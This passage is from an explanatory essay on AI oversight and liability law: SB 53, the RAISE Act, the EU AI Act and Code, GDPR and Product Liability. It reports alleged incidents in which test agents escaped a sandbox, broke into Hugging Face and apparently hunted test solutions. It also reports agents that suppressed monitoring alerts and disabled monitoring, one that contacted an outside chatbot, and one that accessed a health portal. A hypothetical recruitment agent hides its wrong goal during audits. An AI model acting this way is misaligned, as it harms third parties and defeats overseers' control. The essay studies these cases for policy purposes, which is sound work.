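Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt. It excludes deception during evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which is sensible because testers try to provoke deception, and a company that had to report it each time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. But the deception must be directed at the developer, so deceiving a customer, such as the employer with the recruitment agent, doesn't count.

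A company's duty to comply with its own framework is only as strict as the framework, so a company that promises little faces fewer accusations of breaking its promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and the state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

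New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that the legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered a model that autonomously did something its user had not requested, if this provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have applied more easily to a model with a wrong goal, because it required neither deception nor an injury. Illinois's SB 315 includes a similar reporting duty.

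| | Article 26 of the AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Deployers of high-risk systems | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| What triggers the duty | Using the system, and reason to suspect a risk | Development, release, changes in risk, serious incidents | Training and release, internal use, critical safety incidents |
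| Behaviour or tendencies | Behaviour in use | Both, but risk tiers may cover capabilities alone | Capabilities and harmful or deceptive behaviour |
| Evidence due | Logs, reports of risks and incidents | Evaluations, Model Report, incident reports | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
| After a breach | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, if the developer also breaches the Act | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
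| Applies from | December 2027 for listed uses | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks for the test, according to a company statement quoted by Common Dreams. KQED reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

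Hugging Face's investigators believe that the agents looked for the test's solutions instead of solving the problem they had been set, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to such tests. If the investigators are right, the agents put a good score ahead of the task, which resembles reward hacking, and harmed a company that had no part in the test.

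Article 26 did not apply to anyone involved because its duties have not started and a test of hacking ability is not a listed high-risk use. Even if it had applied, OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so there was no separate customer with an overseer who, like a recruiter, could have suspended them. Hugging Face, the victim, had no power over the agents, though it was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July.

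OpenAI's position under the Code is less clear. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, so if this rule applied, an initial report was due by 26 July at the latest. OpenAI could raise two objections:

- The AI Act generally exempts the testing of models that are not yet on the market. This could cover the unreleased model, but would not help with one that was already on sale in the EU.
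- The Act's definition of a serious incident concerns matters such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. A company might argue that access to five datasets is none of these, and under the Code the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording.

The second objection seems weaker, because the Code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report, and under a narrow reading that deadline would rarely apply. The incident could also matter for companies other than OpenAI, because the Code's examples of reasons to update a Model Report include a serious incident or near miss, even one involving "a similar model". If the break-in undermined another developer's argument that its own model was safe to release, that developer should have revised its report too.

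### Why the break-in fell outside SB 53

OpenAI is based in California, which has a law on catastrophic AI risk, but the break-in apparently did not have to be reported there. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The first three kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

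Read literally, the exception for evaluations doesn't cover the fourth kind, deception of the developer. The agents were under evaluation at the time, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive subversion of the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed this test to elicit hacking skill. OpenAI could reply that a test of breaking through defences invites such subversion, though the defences the agents were supposed to attack belonged to the test, not to OpenAI.

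The deception requirement is the larger obstacle. An agent that escapes from a sandbox has subverted a control, but it doesn't meet the definition unless it also deceives its developer, and it may have escaped without misleading anyone. The break-in is still relevant to catastrophic risk, because SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful oversight as one form of it. Even an attack that does limited harm can be evidence that a model could do much more harm.

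Lawyers have not settled whether the break-in triggered a reporting duty under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thinks it "far from clear" that it did. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A stricter reporting duty would not necessarily inform the public, because reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law and the office's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised.

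A later discovery would test the same definition outside an evaluation. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If such an agent suppressed an alert so that staff would believe nothing had happened, that would plausibly be a deceptive technique against the developer, but it would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent only switched off a noisy program that was slowing its work, there would again be no deception, although its overseers would be just as uninformed.

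### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older and more general law. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Neither claim depends on there being 50 injuries or on a model deceiving its developer.

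Part of the case concerns human oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. According to International Business Times UK, he also claims that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly reported only 27. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

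The complaint also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but training continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If the account is accurate, OpenAI lacked a quick enough way to act on what it had detected, and better detection of misalignment would not have fixed that.

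Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, although the court could count violations differently. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta also wants an order that would make OpenAI change how it tests its models, which is probably the more important remedy. A judge would then have to decide what adequate oversight of such a test requires, which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer's own framework.

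### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent also obtained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint against OpenAI cites alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK. The duties that follow from such an event depend on who was running the agent, for what purpose, and what it did once it had access.

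If a developer was training or testing the agent, there would be no deployer in the sense of Article 26, as with Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a large Californian developer would have to follow its own framework for internal use, wherever the affected website was. But it would have to report the incident only if somebody was injured, the damage was catastrophic, or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to health records, though serious for the patients, does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

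Now suppose a company was using the agent for ordinary office work and had never asked it to open the portal. This is closer to what Article 26 covers, because the company is a deployer whose staff could have supervised the agent and stopped it. But Article 26 would apply only if the agent were a high-risk system and fell within the Act's reach, for example because someone used its output in the EU. Office work in Australia would normally fail both tests. The underlying model's developer might have to report the incident under the Code if the access amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach and the developer learned that its model was involved.

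In either case, the agency that held the records could have the clearest duty, because Australian privacy law requires organisations to notify the regulator and the people affected when unauthorised access to personal information is likely to cause serious harm. That duty applies whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, and whatever its goal. But the agency can report only what happened to its records. It can't find out why the AI agent accessed them, because it can't see the agent's training, instructions or logs.

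## Oversight as a way of assigning responsibility

When an AI system harms someone, people often want to know who is to blame before anyone has found out why the system did it. A named overseer gives them an early answer. On one sceptical view, this is the main thing that oversight duties achieve:

1. The rules place a person beside the system and keep a record of her approval.
2. She can rarely see or change what the system pursues.
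3. When the system does harm, her approval ties a human being to it.
4. So the rules change who answers for harm much more than they change how the system behaves.

This claim is too sweeping for ordinary errors, because a recruiter who corrects an AI's misreading of a diploma does prevent harm. It is more plausible when the AI has the wrong goal, which the recruiter can't correct.

### Nine reasons to want a person there

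*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. A recruiter could play any of them, and often several at once.

| Role | Purpose | What the recruiter might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, allow for circumstances | Correct a misread diploma |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt a batch of rejections |
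| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Explain a rejection |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | Read each application herself |
| Accountability | Be someone to hold liable or censure | Sign off each ranking |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that something has been done | Appear in the brochure as "human review" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Make rejections wait for her approval |
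| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep her post |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Answer applicants' questions |

A person can fill the accountability role without improving any decisions. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely state which role they intend, which makes it impossible to tell whether a rule works. Article 14 is clearer than most rules because its stated aim of preventing or minimising risks fits the corrective and resilience roles. The sceptical view is therefore wrong about the article's purpose, though it could still be right about its effects.

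Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Someone without these may be only a "liability sponge", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, people blame an operator who had little control over it. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

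One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer gave enough lift. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

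French investigators named several causes, including the system's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and was starting to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Because this one did, the pilot was the only component left that could have failed under those rules.

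Article 14 could have a similar effect. A provider that has supplied instructions, an override and a stop button could claim that its recruitment agent worked as certified and that the recruiter failed to use the means of oversight she was given.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a machine that gave cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. The press blamed the software, but it reported the accidents only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. A biased recruitment agent would probably also come to light slowly, through statistics, so newspapers might well blame the companies involved. The recruiter is at greater risk of blame inside her own firm, where her name is on every approval.

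### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) accuses companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems look safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products look environmentally friendly. The phrase fits remotely controlled machines, where a person receives sensor readings and sends commands back. Wilson and colleagues argue that deployed decision systems have no such return path. When the recruiter moves an applicant up the list, for example, her correction changes that list but may never reach the agent's training.

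The paper suggests asking how the person affects decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. An employer that advertises human review of every ranking could answer with the share of planted errors its recruiter catches. If it can show only that she attended a course, the charge of humanwashing is fair. However, the paper is a short polemic and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that the law rewards such claims by exempting decisions in which a person took part. European regulators have started to resist this. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who can't in fact overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class.

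### Whom a rejected applicant can hold to account

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply, a well-qualified bookkeeper with two small children applies for a job. The agent with the open wrong goal predicts that she will leave within two years and ranks her fortieth of sixty applicants. The trained recruiter approves the ranking, and the employer rejects her.

A court is unlikely to hold the recruiter liable. Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 binds the employer, and neither gives the applicant a claim against the recruiter personally. Employers are also generally liable for what their staff do at work. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) warns that the nearest operator is often the easiest to sue, but its examples come from driving, defence and healthcare. A recruiter mostly answers to her manager, whereas a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system may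 have to answer personally to patients and a licensing body.

The AI Act gives the applicant no right to compensation. Her best claim is against the employer and is based on EU equality law, which prohibits criteria that look neutral but put one sex at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Predicted length of stay may be such a criterion if it counts against people who have taken parental leave, most of whom are women. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that compensation for sex discrimination in recruitment can't depend on the employer's fault, so the recruiter's training and good faith are no defence. But the applicant must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and her only evidence is one rejection.

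### The SCHUFA judgment

Data protection law could help her find those facts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. The accompanying recital gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a solely automated decision. The recruiter approved this rejection, so it seems to fall outside the article.

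That has been less certain since the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose how much weight it had given each factor. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in legal protection if SCHUFA was right. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

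The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, as the National Law Review summarises. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets this to mean that the involvement of people at the bank made no difference, because they followed the score in almost all cases. But Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took this fact from the German court's description. The applicant would have to show that the recruiter follows the agent almost as closely. A high approval rate would support her case but not prove it.

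If she succeeds, she can demand meaningful information about the logic behind the ranking. Anyone can request their own data under the GDPR's right of access, so Wilson and colleagues overstate the limit when they write that the right applies only to fully automated decisions. But access to information about the system's logic may depend on Article 22. That information would probably reveal the wrong goal only if the provider had knowingly trained the agent on length of stay.

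She could also ask for human intervention. A second recruiter who read her application without seeing the ranking might well invite her to an interview, but the agent would rank the next applicant with small children the same way.

### What the provider owes

The applicant will find it hard to sue the provider, even though it built the agent. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm, but abandoned it in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a person played a role, so even under the directive, the recruiter's approval could have defeated the applicant's claim.

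The new Product Liability Directive is stronger but covers different harms. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even without proof of fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage that occurred. A breach of Article 14 could therefore help a patient claim compensation if a hospital's AI tool missed their bleeding.

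Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for discrimination or purely financial loss alone, such as the loss of a job.

The employer must therefore answer to the applicant first. It can try to recover its costs from the provider under their contract, especially if the brochure promised "the best-qualified candidates". But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, observes that providers disclaim responsibility for later harms while "human-in-the-loop" arrangements shift liability to users and contractors. A regulator can fine the provider for breaching the AI Act regardless of the contract, but the applicant would receive none of the money.

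### Answerability without fault

Baum and colleagues want oversight to settle who answers for harm. In their account, whoever sets the terms on which an AI agent works owes an explanation for harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this duty *strict moral answerability*, and it does not by itself imply blame. She may justify what happened, or admit that it was wrong but show that she could not reasonably have known. She may also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the wrong or apologise.

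The people affected have a right to demand this answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent made its choice. The rejected bookkeeper would therefore be entitled to more than a statement that the system is complex. "We don't know what it ranks by" would be a poor answer, but it would be more useful than a confident guess that she lacked experience, because it would give the employer a reason to find out.

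The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so someone who could not have foreseen a harm and has nothing to change in how she decides has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that even if she had no chance to prevent that particular harm, she is answerable because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of its type.

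This reply also limits who is answerable. The personnel director who chose the agent could have asked what the provider trained it on, or tested it on jobs whose best applicants tend to leave soon. The recruiter, who received a finished agent and 400 applications, had no comparable chance to guard against a wrong goal. She should answer for whether she read the applications, but not for what the agent had learned to pursue. Baum and colleagues' account covers a single person, and this extends it by dividing answerability within a personnel department.

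The provider is answerable if the employer gave sound instructions and the agent failed to follow them. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide up, so in their view more than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. They leave open who should pay compensation.

### Whether liability changes the goal

Assigning responsibility can also make systems better. An employer that has paid compensation for one biased agent has a reason to demand evidence about the next one, and providers that can supply it will win customers. Liability without fault strengthens this incentive, because an employer can't protect itself by not checking for bias. Under a fault-based rule, an employer that finds a bias and doesn't fix it is in a worse position than one that never checked.

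The incentive depends on how often injured people discover and prove what happened. Suppose a provider estimates a 20% chance that its agent has a wrong goal that would cost applicants €10 million in total. A test that would reliably find and correct the goal costs €300,000. If the provider had to pay for the whole loss, its expected liability without the test would be €2 million, so the test would be worth buying. If successful claims recovered only a tenth of the loss, its expected liability would be €200,000, and a provider that cared only about liability would skip the test. The test saves the provider money only if claims would recover more than 15% of the loss.

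Larger payments could make up for missed cases. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes that providers vouch for real human oversight by promising to pay clients if it fails. If a failure would cost the client *v* and the client can prove it with probability *θ*, the promised payment must be at least

*v* / *θ*

to cover the loss on average. For a loss of €50,000, that is €100,000 if the client can prove half of all failures, but €1 million if it can prove one in twenty. The provider may not have the money, and courts may refuse to enforce so large a multiple of the loss. Bauer puts the multiple that English courts have historically allowed at about four, so there the promise works only if clients can prove at least a quarter of failures. He bases such figures on legal sources and a model, not on measured outcomes.

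If the agent conceals a wrong goal, *θ* is very small, because the agent ranks by suitability whenever it recognises an audit. Liability may then encourage the employer to collect clean audits and signed approvals, which help it defend against a claim but do not change the agent's goal.

A case described by Crootof and colleagues shows why it matters who takes the blame. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the crew lost track of which station was steering. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the same system. After surveying its crews, it decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

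Boeing, too, initially blamed the pilots after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system was flawed and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it. Authorities kept the aircraft grounded until Boeing changed the system. Responsibility had shifted from the pilots to a company that could change the design, and regulators could stop that company from selling the aircraft unchanged.

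Even when a legal claim succeeds, the remedy may be more oversight. Michigan used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud without human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. That probably spared many people a false accusation, but adding reviewers does not by itself fix the program.

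In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that holding people liable will be enough, because people can't fully control the goals of AI agents. They propose companies owned by people and run by AI systems, which could hold money and be sued. A system that needed the company's money to pursue its goals would have a reason to avoid paying damages. That incentive could influence only a system that plans around costs. The recruitment agent owns nothing and would predict length of stay however large the fine, so the provider would have to retrain it. A system that did plan around costs would also have a reason to hide any harm it caused if it was unlikely to be caught.

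### People who can change the system and people who watch it

Crootof and colleagues look for four things in a responsible decision-maker, and whether the recruiter has them depends on the agent's fault. If the agent misreads a diploma and the recruiter has the original, the training to understand it and three minutes to check, she can fairly be held responsible for missing the error. If the agent ranks applicants by length of stay, she lacks the information to recognise that goal and the power to change it, however much time she has. Blaming her may make her more careful with individual applicants, but she still can't retrain the agent.

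The provider can change the goal, so it should answer for what it trained the agent on and how it tested the result. Like the recruiter, the employer can't retrain the agent, but it can compare the agent's rankings with how well people later did their jobs, demand an explanation, and stop using the agent. It also decides how much time the recruiter has to review the rankings. These are good reasons to hold the employer responsible even though it didn't build the agent.

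The recruiter can still report what she notices, as the Navy's crews did. An employer that wants such reports should hold her responsible for reporting suspicions, not for having approved the earlier rankings. Otherwise each report would be evidence against her. The employer should also record what the agent showed her when she approved a ranking. If that record contained only names and scores, an investigator would know to start with the people who chose to show her nothing else.
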